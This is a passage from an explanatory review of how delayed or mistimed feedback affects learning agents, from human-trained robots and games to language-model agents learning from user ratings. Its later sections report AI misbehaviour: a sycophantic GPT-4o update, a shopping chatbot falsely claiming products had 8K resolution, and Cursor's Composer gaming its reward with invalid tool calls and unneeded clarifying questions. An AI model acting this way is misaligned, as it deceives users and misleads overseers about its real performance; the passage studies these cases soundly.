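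Late feedback does less harm when the agent moves in other ways. If the agent walks steadily towards the goal, every recent step deserves praise, so a delay makes no difference. If it wanders at random, late feedback is mostly noise. All the learners in the experiment made some random moves, which would have broken up any back-and-forth pattern. An average over many runs could therefore show no harm even if late feedback sometimes misled the agent.

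The experiment also can't show how much of DQN-TAMER's success came from correcting for delay. Unlike reward shaping, DQN-TAMER both spreads the credit to account for delay and keeps feedback separate from the game's rewards. A version of DQN-TAMER without the delay correction would have separated these effects, but it was not among the four learners.

### Recent work on random delays

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (October 2026) studies a related problem, in which experts take over a robot's controls too late. If a person grabs the wheel just before a self-driving robot hits a tree, the robot learns how to avoid trees but not how to stay on its path. The researchers found that robots generally learned less from late takeovers than from prompt ones, although the late ones could have helped by adding variety.

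One method assumes that an expert takes over when recent errors add up to more than a threshold, which is higher when the expert is distracted. The expert later reports roughly how high the threshold was. Suppose an expert with a threshold of 5 took over during one stretch of driving, and an expert with a threshold of 3 did not take over during another. The errors must add up to more than 5 in the first stretch and no more than 3 in the second, so the first was worse. If the thresholds were swapped, the comparison would not show which stretch was worse. The program uses many such comparisons to learn a cost for each action, which helps it work out which actions before a takeover were at fault. This led to fewer crashes in simulated driving and walking tasks.

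The method therefore needs a rough record of each delay. It also caps the delay by ignoring errors before a fixed window. Experts who take over occasionally can probably say afterwards how slow they were. A person training Deep TAMER makes around a thousand presses in 15 minutes and could hardly do this for each one.

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) addresses random delays that the agent can't observe, which come from the time the machine takes to sense its surroundings, compute an action and carry it out. A robot that acts on outdated observations has a different problem from one whose trainer praises it late. Methods for handling late feedback, such as GUIDE and peaked eligibility traces, still rely on some knowledge of its timing.

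### What a simulated trainer leaves out

A simulated trainer makes only the mistakes its programmer has thought of. In *DQN-TAMER*, feedback was never early and never more than two steps late, and difficult judgements took no longer than easy ones. The learner assumed the correct maximum delay and an average delay of 1 step, only slightly above the true average of 0.8. In Mountain Car, by contrast, a real trainer's feedback could easily be five steps late.

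Poole and Lee also object that the simulated trainer's verdicts, like its timing, are unrealistic. Real trainers lean towards praise and change their standards as the learner improves, whereas this one applied the same rule throughout. The rule was also imperfect regardless of timing, because a step towards the goal may lead the agent into a wall.

A simulation can also overstate how well a method works if both rest on the same assumptions. In the research on late takeovers, the simulated expert steps in when the learner's errors pass a threshold, as the learning method assumes. Success in this test shows that the method works if experts behave that way, but doesn't show whether real experts do.

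A programmer could make simulated trainers more realistic by having them give some feedback early, or respond more slowly when a judgement is harder, and then see which methods fail. Recordings of real trainers could supply the delays.

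## Trials in which people train artificial agents live

Human trainers give rewards late, early and inconsistently. Researchers can't control these trainers' reaction times, but they can control how the program corrects for them. People could train the same program with and without the correction, or with different assumed delays, while everything else stays the same. The best-known live trials instead tested whether people could train a program at all, or whether a new method worked better than an old one.

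### The early trials

| Task and method | Trainers | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris, TAMER | 9 | Two practice runs, then one that counted | About 66 lines a game by the third game |
| Mountain Car, TAMER | 19 | One practice run, then two that counted | Faster early learning than self-taught programs |
| Atari Bowling, Deep TAMER | 9 | 15 minutes, after 10 of practice | All nine programs at least matched their trainers, and six beat them |
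| Nexi robot, TAMER | 1 researcher | 5 to 27 minutes per behaviour | Five behaviours learned |
| TurtleBot robot, COACH | 1 researcher | Under 2 minutes per behaviour | Five behaviours learned |

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) first reported the Tetris trial. Five of the trainers knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. The closest self-taught program needed 120 games to reach 50 lines, though others eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. The instructions in *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) told trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 of real training.

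Each action in Tetris was the final placement of a piece. The program credited the trainer's press to the previous placement, not the current one, which corrects for a delay of exactly one action. This was possible because the pieces fell slowly. The program chose its next placement before the feedback on the last one arrived, so Knox and Stone warn that it could repeat an unwanted move once before the trainer's punishment took effect. Late feedback causes this repeat, but it isn't a spurious behaviour, because the program still credits the punishment to the right move.

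The actions in Mountain Car came too fast for this, so Knox and Stone used their credit window. On average, the human-trained programs beat a self-taught program for the first five attempts and then did about as well. Programs trained by the five least successful trainers did somewhat worse than the self-taught one. Those trainers might have pressed late, changed their minds often or misjudged how to drive the car, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

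Deep TAMER's programs overtook their trainers' average Bowling score after about seven minutes. Warnell and colleagues also had five people train the original TAMER on the same game, and it failed to learn. They attribute this to its simple linear model, which could not process screen images. The two methods also used late presses differently, but a better delay correction is unlikely to help a program that can't interpret the images.

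*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* compared COACH with TAMER on the TurtleBot. TAMER learned three of the five behaviours but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. In one, the robot had to travel back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. After the trainer taught it what to do at the cylinder, it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course. In the other, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and finally rewarded the whole approach with the +4 button, but TAMER has no way to reward such a long stretch of behaviour. The two methods assumed different delays, but the researchers attribute the forgetting to differences in how the methods interpreted the size of a reward.

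So none of these trials varied the delay correction alone. Mountain Car, the faster task, can't serve as a comparison for Tetris either, because the two games have almost nothing in common.

*Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016) describes a smaller trial with very fast actions. One man trained the elbow of a small humanoid robot to follow a repeated movement. He controlled it partly through electrical signals from his forearm muscles, and in some sessions he also pressed keys to reward or punish it. The program chose a new movement about every 30 milliseconds for roughly 20 minutes. It learned worst when the man's key presses were its only reward.

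Mathewson and Pilarski suspect that his rewards were noisy and that the method of spreading them over time introduced errors. Their published settings support the second suspicion. Each reward carried over to later movements, not earlier ones, and shrank to 1% of its size after a single step. The program also kept an eligibility trace with a decay factor of 0.3, so a movement made seven steps earlier got only 0.02% as much direct credit as the current one. Seven steps took about 0.2 seconds, and hardly anyone reacts faster than that. Late presses could still help, because the program could pass some credit back by learning which arm positions tended to come before rewards. Giving control signals and rewards at the same time was also tiring, which may explain some of the poor performance.

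### Fifty untrained trainers

*GUIDE* reports a much larger trial, with 50 adults who knew nothing about the games or the learning algorithm. The researchers told them only to judge how well the agent was doing. Each person gave ten minutes of feedback by hovering a mouse, so the program received a rating at every step instead of an occasional click.

The trial used three games. In Bowling, the agent chose where to release the ball, when to start steering it and in which direction. In Find Treasure, it had 15 seconds to reach a treasure in a maze, and could see only the parts of the maze it had visited. Hide-and-Seek used the same kind of maze, but the target was another player that ran away when the agent came near.

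At each step the program added the person's rating to the game's reward and learned from the total. Meanwhile, a second neural network learned to imitate the person's ratings. After ten minutes the person stopped rating, and this network supplied the ratings for another ten minutes.

To correct for delay, GUIDE moved every rating 2 seconds earlier in Bowling and 1 second earlier in the other two games. The developers had tried the system on themselves and found that these values best matched the ratings to the behaviour they meant to rate. They acknowledge that the delay differs between people but used the same values for everyone.

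The methods performed similarly in Bowling. In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of DDPG, the same learning algorithm without human feedback, and GUIDE reached DDPG's final level in half the time. Its success rate was also up to 50% higher than that of a version of Deep TAMER the developers had adapted to these games. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE beat this version by up to 40 percentage points.

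These are good results for people with no experience, and they show that a rough, fixed correction can be enough for useful training. They don't show how much the correction contributed, because GUIDE's trainers gave continuous ratings and its programs also learned from the game's rewards, whereas Deep TAMER relied on human feedback alone.

The two methods' assumptions about delay may also have put Deep TAMER at a disadvantage. In the maze games, it credited each press to behaviour from 0.2 to 1 second earlier. If people typically took about a second to respond, as GUIDE assumed, many presses would have come too late to be credited to the behaviour they were about. But clicking may be quicker than moving a mouse along a scale, so the two methods may need different delays.

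GUIDE's programs also took into account feedback far into the future, with a discount factor of 0.99, while Deep TAMER's used only immediate feedback. Including future feedback makes a program more tolerant of late ratings. Suppose a rating of 1 for a left turn arrives one step late, when the agent is reversing. A program that uses only immediate feedback gives the turn no credit. A program with a discount factor of 0.99 can value the turn at 0.99 because the turn led to the rewarded step, provided the screen shows that the agent has just turned. But it values the reverse at 1, so it has learned a spurious behaviour along with the target behaviour.

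A program that looks far ahead can also fall into the loops that Knox and Stone warned about, in which it collects praise forever instead of finishing the task. The rules of the maze games probably prevented this. The program lost 1 point at every step, and the highest possible rating was 1. If the program added the two, as the paper describes, no step before the treasure could be worth more than 0, so it could not gain points by delaying.

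GUIDE's developers trained some agents on artificial feedback, which rewarded exploration and, once the target was in view, closeness to it. This feedback had no delay or mistakes, and they treated the resulting performance as the best GUIDE could achieve. Agents with the most able human trainers came closer to this level than the average agent did. The remaining gap could be due to late ratings or poor ones. The developers could have isolated the effect of timing by delaying the artificial feedback by a second, with and without a correction, but they did not.

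### Quick reflexes and Hide-and-Seek

Before training, each person took six short tests, including a reflex test in which they clicked as soon as a yellow screen turned green. According to *GUIDE*, people who did better on the tests overall trained more successful agents. Two puzzles about rotating and fitting shapes were the best predictors. In Hide-and-Seek, people with quicker reflexes also tended to get better results.

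The developers think this is because Hide-and-Seek changes quickly, so a fast response is more likely to match the right behaviour. This is plausible, but the program's fixed subtraction of 1 second complicates it. After this correction, someone who takes 1.3 seconds to respond is still 0.3 seconds late, and someone who takes 0.7 seconds is 0.3 seconds too early. If only alignment mattered, both would do equally badly, and the best trainers would be those who took about a second.

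The fastest people would have the best-aligned ratings only if nearly everyone took longer than a second. That may be true, because the developers who chose that value knew the games and the participants did not. Quick people may also have been more attentive, or better at following a chase. Six tests and three games also give 18 possible links, so one could easily appear by chance.

A simple way to separate these explanations would be to measure each person's delay in the game and correct for it. If quick reflexes help only by improving the timing of rewards, this correction should remove most of their advantage.

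### Turning ratings into comparisons

The network that took over from GUIDE's trainers learned from their ratings, including the mistaken ones. If a person's praise for turning was regularly credited to reversing, the network would learn to rate reversing highly and keep doing so after the person had left. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) tried to make this network more reliable, using the recordings of GUIDE's 50 trainers rather than running a new live trial.

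The same person often gave very different ratings to almost identical behaviour at moments far apart in the session, probably because people's standards change. A trainer may praise an agent for exploring a maze at first and later expect it to head for the treasure. A network trained to predict the exact ratings must then fit contradictory examples.

Pref-GUIDE therefore uses the ratings only to compare pieces of behaviour that occurred close together. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover 5 seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher rating counts as better, unless the difference is less than 5% of the rating scale, in which case it records a tie. The network then learns a score r for each piece of behaviour, such that the probability of preferring A to B is

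e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 1 point more than B, this probability is about 73%. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so a trainer who becomes stricter and lowers every rating by the same amount does not change the comparisons.

A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, trains a separate network for each of the 50 people. All 50 networks then vote on each pair, and a final network learns from the average vote.

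The agents continued training without people for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games. The individual version clearly beat GUIDE in all three games with ratings from the 15 people who had done best on the tests, but did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure with ratings from all 50. The voting version did best in every comparison, and in both maze games it beat even the artificial feedback with no delay. The agents learned these tasks well despite any timing errors that remained in the ratings.

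When Ji and Chen compared ratings from the whole session instead of from 5-second windows, performance dropped. This supports their view that standards drift. It doesn't show that comparisons fix errors of timing, and a constant delay survives them completely. Imagine a trainer whose ratings arrive half a second late even after the correction:

| Half-second | Robot's movement | Trainer's opinion of it | Rating the program stores for it |
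|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Left turn | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | Reverse | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Stop | 0 | −0.4 |

The trainer likes the turn best and the reverse least, but the program ranks reversing above turning, and the difference of 0.8 is far too large to count as a tie. If the robot usually reverses after a turn, the same wrong ranking will recur in window after window.

Irregular delays are less serious. If the correction is sometimes too long and sometimes too short, the resulting comparisons will conflict, and the network should learn only a weak preference from them. Voting can help in the same way with differences between people, because fast and slow trainers' errors fall on opposite sides of the right moment. But if 1 second is too short for most of the 50, most of the networks will make the same error and outvote the rest.

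Late ratings could account for some of the inconsistency that Ji and Chen attribute to changing standards. If a rating is for what the agent did a second earlier, two identical moments will receive different ratings whenever the agent arrived at them differently. Changing standards should make ratings of similar behaviour disagree more as the time between them grows, whereas timing errors should make them disagree even seconds apart if different behaviour came before.

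### Slowing and pausing the agent

An interface can also prevent some timing errors by giving the trainer more time to respond before the agent's next action. Nexi's longer actions had this purpose, but the trial can't show how well they worked.

Knox and colleagues made several refinements on the same day, including an alarm that sounded when the cameras lost track of the object. They then taught the remaining four behaviours in consecutive sessions, each with less than ten minutes of active training, compared with 27 minutes for the first. By then the trainer had also found a better strategy and had another half a day of practice.

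Slowing everything down is often impractical. Knox and Stone point out that it may change the nature of a task, and that it may be impossible with a real machine such as a helicopter. A compromise is to slow down only when feedback would be most useful. In *A Need for Speed*, by Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, an agent adapted its speed while non-experts trained it. Kurzweil Library's *Using animal training techniques to teach robots household chores* describes this agent as a virtual dog whose slower movements showed trainers that it was unsure what to do, so they could guide it more clearly.

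Slowing down helps because it gives the trainer more time to respond, so fewer actions come between the behaviour and the reward, and because it shows the trainer where a reward is needed. An experimenter could test the effect of the extra time alone by having the dog slow down at random moments, and the effect of the information alone by having it tilt its head when uncertain while still moving at full speed.

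A short wait before the agent responds may also make it more pleasant to teach. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* recommends such a wait after comparing four ways of teaching an agent, and lists response speed among the features that most affected teachers' satisfaction. But those teachers gave advice, not rewards for past actions, so the study does not test whether a wait helps match rewards to the right behaviour.

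Pausing lets the trainer think for as long as needed. The TurtleBot's trainer had a button that paused training. Nexi's trainer had one button that switched learning off and another that switched it off and made the robot stand still, and used them a good deal. Training one behaviour took 16.4 minutes in total, but learning was on for only 7.3 of them.

If a pause turns off learning but lets the robot keep moving, a reward given after learning resumes can still be credited to the wrong movement. Freezing the robot as well means nothing new happens while the trainer decides. But the trainer also needs time to press the pause button, so the robot may already have begun to reverse when it stops. The program would still have to correct for that delay, as it would with a tap that marks the moment. Neither robot trial compared training with and without a pause.

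### Replaying, marking and asking

With a replay, the trainer doesn't need to react quickly. The program could keep the last ten seconds of video and let the trainer drag markers to the start and end of the behaviour before rating it. Unlike a tap during training, the markers could show when the behaviour began. They would also work for anticipatory feedback, since a trainer who pressed "good" just before the robot turned could move the markers forward to the turn.

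The main drawback of replays is the time they take. They interrupt the training, and an agent that has to react to quickly changing surroundings can't always wait. Replays also can't help a trainer who doesn't know which movement made the difference.

Warnell and colleagues contrast Deep TAMER with a 2017 method by Christiano and others that uses no live feedback. People instead compare recorded clips of the program's behaviour, so their reaction time doesn't matter, but the program still has to infer which part of a clip they liked. The method also needed about 10 million steps of simulated practice, whereas Deep TAMER learned from a few thousand steps of live play on an ordinary laptop.

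The program could also ask the trainer which action a button press was meant for. Knox and colleagues' robot, which announced its next action, came close to this because its trainer had separate buttons for judging the current action and the next one. But the buttons did not distinguish between the several actions the robot might have taken in the past second.

Asking the trainer about every press would take too long. At three seconds a question, it would add 50 minutes to a 15-minute Deep TAMER session, while twenty questions would add one minute. The program could save its questions for presses that its credit window divides between two very different actions, such as turning and reversing. It could also ask about a few presses at random and use the answers to estimate how late or early this trainer usually is.

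### Which behaviour did the late reward strengthen?

These trials produced many scores but very few descriptions of a specific wrong behaviour that an agent learned from a mistimed reward. The clearest candidate is the Minecraft agent that got stuck turning left and right, which Arumugam and colleagues blamed on overlapping credit windows. One could test this explanation by shortening the windows and seeing whether the loop disappeared.

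Other cases involve either no identified wrong behaviour or one that wasn't linked to timing. Knox and colleagues don't name any action that Nexi's lag wrongly strengthened. The TurtleBot that moved off after a reward for staying still had learned the wrong thing, but the size of the reward caused this. The man who trained the robot elbow got poor results from his key presses, but those results are only an average error in the joint's angle.

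An agent's average score doesn't show whether it has learned a spurious behaviour. A low score can have many other causes, and an agent can score well despite the behaviour. For example, a treasure-hunting agent that reverses briefly after every left turn will still find most of the treasure.

GUIDE's recordings could help settle the matter, since they contain both the ratings given by 50 people and the behaviour of the agents they trained. A researcher could identify actions that usually followed highly rated ones within a second and check whether they became more frequent than equally useful actions that did not. Tang and colleagues found the effects of dopamine in mice by similarly analysing what came before and after each release.

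The recordings would also make it fairly easy to run a version of the missing experiment. Ji and Chen have already shown how to train new networks on the old ratings and let the agents continue from the point where the people left. Someone could repeat this with the ratings moved back by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds and everything else unchanged. If mistimed ratings teach spurious behaviour, the wrong shifts should produce agents that favour whatever tended to come just before or just after the behaviour the trainer liked. Unlike live training, the test would not let a person press "bad" on seeing the agent start to reverse.

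## Evidence from AI systems that learn from their users

When a user clicks a thumbs-up under a language model's reply, the system links the click to that reply. The reply doesn't change while the user reads it, so there is little need to correct for reaction time.

A user's single judgment may cover a thousand words, or a long series of actions by an agent that searches files, runs programs and edits documents. Users also often judge before they know whether the advice was sound or the program works.

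### One thumbs-up for forty steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a fault in a program, and the agent takes 40 steps. At step 17 it reads an error log that reveals the fault, and only this step determines whether it succeeds. In the other steps it opens files it doesn't need, runs a test twice and tidies a table. The user clicks thumbs-up. If the training method credits all 40 steps equally, reading the log gets 2.5% of the credit and the other 39 steps share the remaining 97.5%.

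A single run can't show which step mattered, but several attempts at the same task might. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a common training method called GRPO, which scores each run against the others in its group:

score = (R − μ) / σ

Here R is the run's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If successful runs earn a reward of 1, failed runs earn 0, and half the runs succeed, then each successful run scores +1 and each failed run scores −1. Every step in a run gets that run's score.

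Suppose the agent succeeds whenever it reads the log and never otherwise. The average score of a step then depends on the company it keeps:

| Step | Successful runs that include it | Failed runs that include it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the log | 100% | 0% | +1 |
| Repeating a test, at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Opening a settings file, usually in the same runs as the log | 80% | 20% | +0.6 |
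| Copying the log, always after reading it | 100% | 0% | +1 |
| Listing the files, in every run | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The comparison removes the credit for repeating the test, but not the credit for opening the settings file. A researcher could show that the remaining credit is a mistake by looking only at runs in which the agent read the log, since these succeed equally often whether or not the agent opened the settings file. A researcher cannot make the same comparison for copying the log, because the agent never reads the log without copying it. The robot that always reversed after turning left posed the same problem.

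Small groups also produce coincidences. In a group of eight runs with four successes, a useless step that the agent takes at random in half its runs has a 1 in 256 chance of appearing in all four successes and none of the failures. With 39 such steps, the chance that at least one follows this pattern is about 14%. With 16 runs, half of them successful, that chance falls to about 0.06%.

If all eight runs succeed, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing. If only one succeeds, each of its 40 steps scores +2.65, and there is no second successful run to compare it with to find out which steps were unnecessary.

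Training can also reinforce useless steps that come after the decisive one. Once the agent has read the log, success is certain, so every later step scores +1, as when a trainer rewards an agent at every step. Tan and colleagues trace this kind of error to GRPO's baseline, which is the average reward for the whole task and doesn't rise once a run has passed its hardest point.

Comparison also requires the agent to vary its behaviour. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), which trained small language models on puzzles, points out that training on outcomes can reward only actions the agent takes. The results were otherwise fairly encouraging, because if the models already sometimes tried the right action, training made them more decisive rather than more stubborn.

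Ordinary use provides much weaker comparisons than these experiments. A user normally sees one run and rates it once. The developer can compare it with other users' runs, but those users gave the agent different tasks. If the agent tends to write a plan before easy tasks, and easy tasks usually earn a thumbs-up, planning will look useful even if it doesn't help.

### Credit for single steps

Much of the 2026 research on language-model agents tries to divide the credit for a run more finely among its steps. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Environmental Feedback* that giving every step equal credit strengthens redundant steps in successful runs and weakens useful steps in failed ones.

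Tan and colleagues show the language model the final outcome of a successful run and measure the probability it then assigns to each action. They divide each probability by the run's average, and a ratio above 1 means extra credit. For example, an action with a probability of 0.9 in a run that averages 0.75 has a ratio of 1.2. They add a correction based on this ratio to the usual GRPO score. In successful runs they cancel negative corrections, so a redundant step still shares in the general reward but gets no bonus.

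On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method had a success rate of 91.4%, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rates were 73.8% and 66.1%. Agents trained with the method also settled at about 5.8 steps per run on WebShop, compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

The shorter runs are good evidence that the method removed useless steps. Tan and colleagues also report a falling share of redundant actions, but they counted an action as redundant if their own method gave it a low score. The size of the improvement is less certain, because they took their GRPO results from an earlier paper. Huo and colleagues, who also used published results, list GRPO at 83.3% on ALFWorld and 75.0% on WebShop with the same model. That WebShop figure is higher than the one for Tan's method.

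The look back also relies on the model's assessment of which actions are relevant. Nobody reruns the task with an action removed to see whether it still succeeds, so a plausible but useless action, such as checking the price twice, could receive extra credit.

Huo and colleagues use the environment's responses instead. In ALFWorld, a reply such as "Nothing happens" counts against an action, and one such as "You open the drawer" counts in its favour. The method also penalises a run of recent actions without progress. It reached 96.0% on ALFWorld and 78.9% on WebShop with the larger of their two models. The method can detect an action that had no effect, but it would still count opening an unnecessary drawer as progress.

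Another approach compares different choices made in the same situation. This would handle the case of the agent that had already read the log, since its next steps would be compared only with one another. But *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) notes that such methods often need the agent to return to the same states or pass recognisable milestones. *TRCA* (2026) points out that methods built around successful runs also have little to work with early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds.

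Even two choices from the same state may lead to different results because of what happened later. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each local comparison more weight when results depend mainly on the action chosen, and less when they depend mainly on later actions and chance.

Rewards for whole runs can teach some finer distinctions without any of these additions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that were rewarded only for their final judgement of an attempt but still became better at finding its first wrong step. On a test with agents' runs, the average accuracy of three models rose by 2.5, 4.5 and 5.4 percentage points. The gains were smaller than in mathematics, partly because an agent may fail by omitting something, and then there is no wrong step to find.

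### What users say next

A user who replies "I asked for one word" has given more information than a thumbs-down. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use such messages to assign credit within a reply. They compare the probability of each token in the original reply before and after showing the model the user's next message:

credit = log(probability with the message / probability without it)

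In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an extra word from 0.5 to 0.05, that word's credit is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. The word "yes" can keep its credit because the complaint wasn't about it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 follow-up messages. One model with 8 billion parameters improved on all five main measures. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions exactly rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A model half that size gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard problems, including mathematics and coding, fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

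Some of the user messages had nothing to do with the model's previous reply, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4 after the model had written an email. The credits were close to zero, so an unrelated message had little effect on the email's wording. Sometimes a change of subject produced slightly positive credits, as if the user had mildly approved. These were selected examples, and they don't show whether such small credits add up over millions of conversations.

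Other researchers have had less success with follow-up messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, helped with short questions that people had written for a test, but not with longer and more complex ones. Kleine Buening's main experiment used conversations that researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. With unfiltered conversations, the larger model gained less on AlpacaEval and did slightly worse on hard problems.

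### Verdicts before the consequences

A follow-up message can contain only what the user knows at the time. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping advice, which a customer may like until the product arrives. A chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. In one set of simulations, another language model played the customer and rated the conversation immediately. As training went on, the ratings rose but the customers' purchases became worse. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three had it, but the chatbot claimed that two did.

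Liang and colleagues then simulated the purchase and let the customer see the outcome before rating the conversation. The outcome depended on the product's real features, not the chatbot's claims, so a false promise could no longer lead to a good rating. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After this training, the chatbot admitted that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

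They also tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people, who each needed a product that met a requirement. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy and again after learning whether the product met the requirement. Utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

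| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given before the outcome were almost equal, so a company that collected only those could not have told which chatbot gave better advice. The effect may be larger or smaller in real shops, because the participants chose from ready-made questions and didn't spend their own money. But the large gap between the later ratings is strong evidence that the timing of a rating can matter even when it is assigned to the right reply.

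Waiting longer also makes a rating harder to attribute to the advice. Someone who rates a travel plan after the trip knows more about the plan, but the weather and their own choices have also affected the trip. Simulating a single purchase largely avoids this problem, because little else happens between the advice and the outcome.

Some users give feedback without ever seeing the outcome. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models every night on the day's attempts that seemed to have pleased simulated users. In one experiment, the models acted as customer service agents for an airline and a shop. The customers could see the conversation but not the database that showed whether the agent had completed the task. A separate model read the customers' reactions and selected the conversations in which they seemed satisfied. The agent had completed the task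 in only about 20% of those conversations, and in the rest the customers had thanked it even though it had failed.

Before this training, the reader had labelled customers as satisfied after 50% of successful shop tasks and 6% of failed ones. For airline tasks, the figures were 6% and 30%. The contingency ΔP between success and approval was therefore 0.44 in the shop and −0.24 at the airline, where failed tasks were more likely to get approval than successful ones. The larger of the two models tested completed 23% of its test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. Similar models that learned only from true successes also fell, to 13%, so bad verdicts were not the only cause.

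Even when users knew the outcome, their politeness could mislead the system. In an experiment with WebShop, an earlier version of the reader took "thank you so much for trying" as full approval. On the first night, three of five models learned from one to three failed attempts approved in this way, and almost stopped buying anything. Each step counted as a separate training example, so a failed 15-step attempt had about five times the influence of a successful three-step one. Counting each attempt once reduced the number of models that almost stopped buying from three of five to two of five.

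Kongsilp then built a reader that first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells after failures for approval, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of five models did nearly as well as those that learned from the true outcome. By day 60 they had lost most of their gains, although few of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp could not explain this decline.

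### What companies have reported

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong in a public product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

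The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.8. The flattering reply gets the higher combined score if clicks have more than 40% of the weight.

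Tests before the release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

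The code editor Cursor learns from its users much more quickly. Its Tab model suggests the next change to a program, and the user accepts or ignores the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

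0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. The actual reward is more complicated. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor also trains Composer, an agent for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison between versions, Composer's edits stayed in users' programs 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

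The system records which suggestion each user responded to, so the five hours are not the kind of feedback delay that misled the robot. Frequent updates ensure that the training data come from a recent version of the model. The delay that affects what users know is the time they take to respond, which for Composer is usually under an hour.

Jackson and colleagues describe two unwanted behaviours, one of which involved invalid tool calls. Their model, Composer, calls tools to do things such as read a file, and the training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer could therefore avoid a bad score by making an invalid call, and it began to do so on tasks it was likely to fail. Counting these calls as failures fixed the problem.

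Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid the penalty for bad code by asking a question. If an edit had a 40% chance of earning +1 and a 60% chance of earning −1, its expected reward would be −0.2, so Composer would do better to ask a question and earn 0. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

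GitHub had a problem with judging suggestions from Copilot, its programming assistant, by whether users accepted them at first. *The road to better completions* explains that optimising for acceptance could favour short, simple suggestions, and that users sometimes accepted code and deleted it later. GitHub now also measures how much accepted code users keep, a simple form of hindsight. An early version of Copilot's training rewarded longer suggestions too strongly, and the model added too many comments.

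### Is this superstition?

Flattery differs from the habits of Skinner's pigeons, which were fed whatever they did. Some users probably click thumbs-up because a reply flatters them, so the flattery causes the reward, and better credit assignment would strengthen it more efficiently. Composer's broken calls and unnecessary questions were also effective at avoiding bad scores. OpenAI and Cursor had to change what they rewarded rather than the timing of the reward.

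Cases where customers thanked an agent that had failed are mixed. The thanks did not depend on success, but they may have depended on something else, such as whether the agent sounded as if it had finished. Kongsilp did not test this possibility, but if it is true, the models learned a behaviour that did earn thanks.

A useless step that survives because successful runs happen to contain it is a better match. A habit that OpenAI found in its models after releasing GPT-5.1 in late 2025 also matches in part. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the release.

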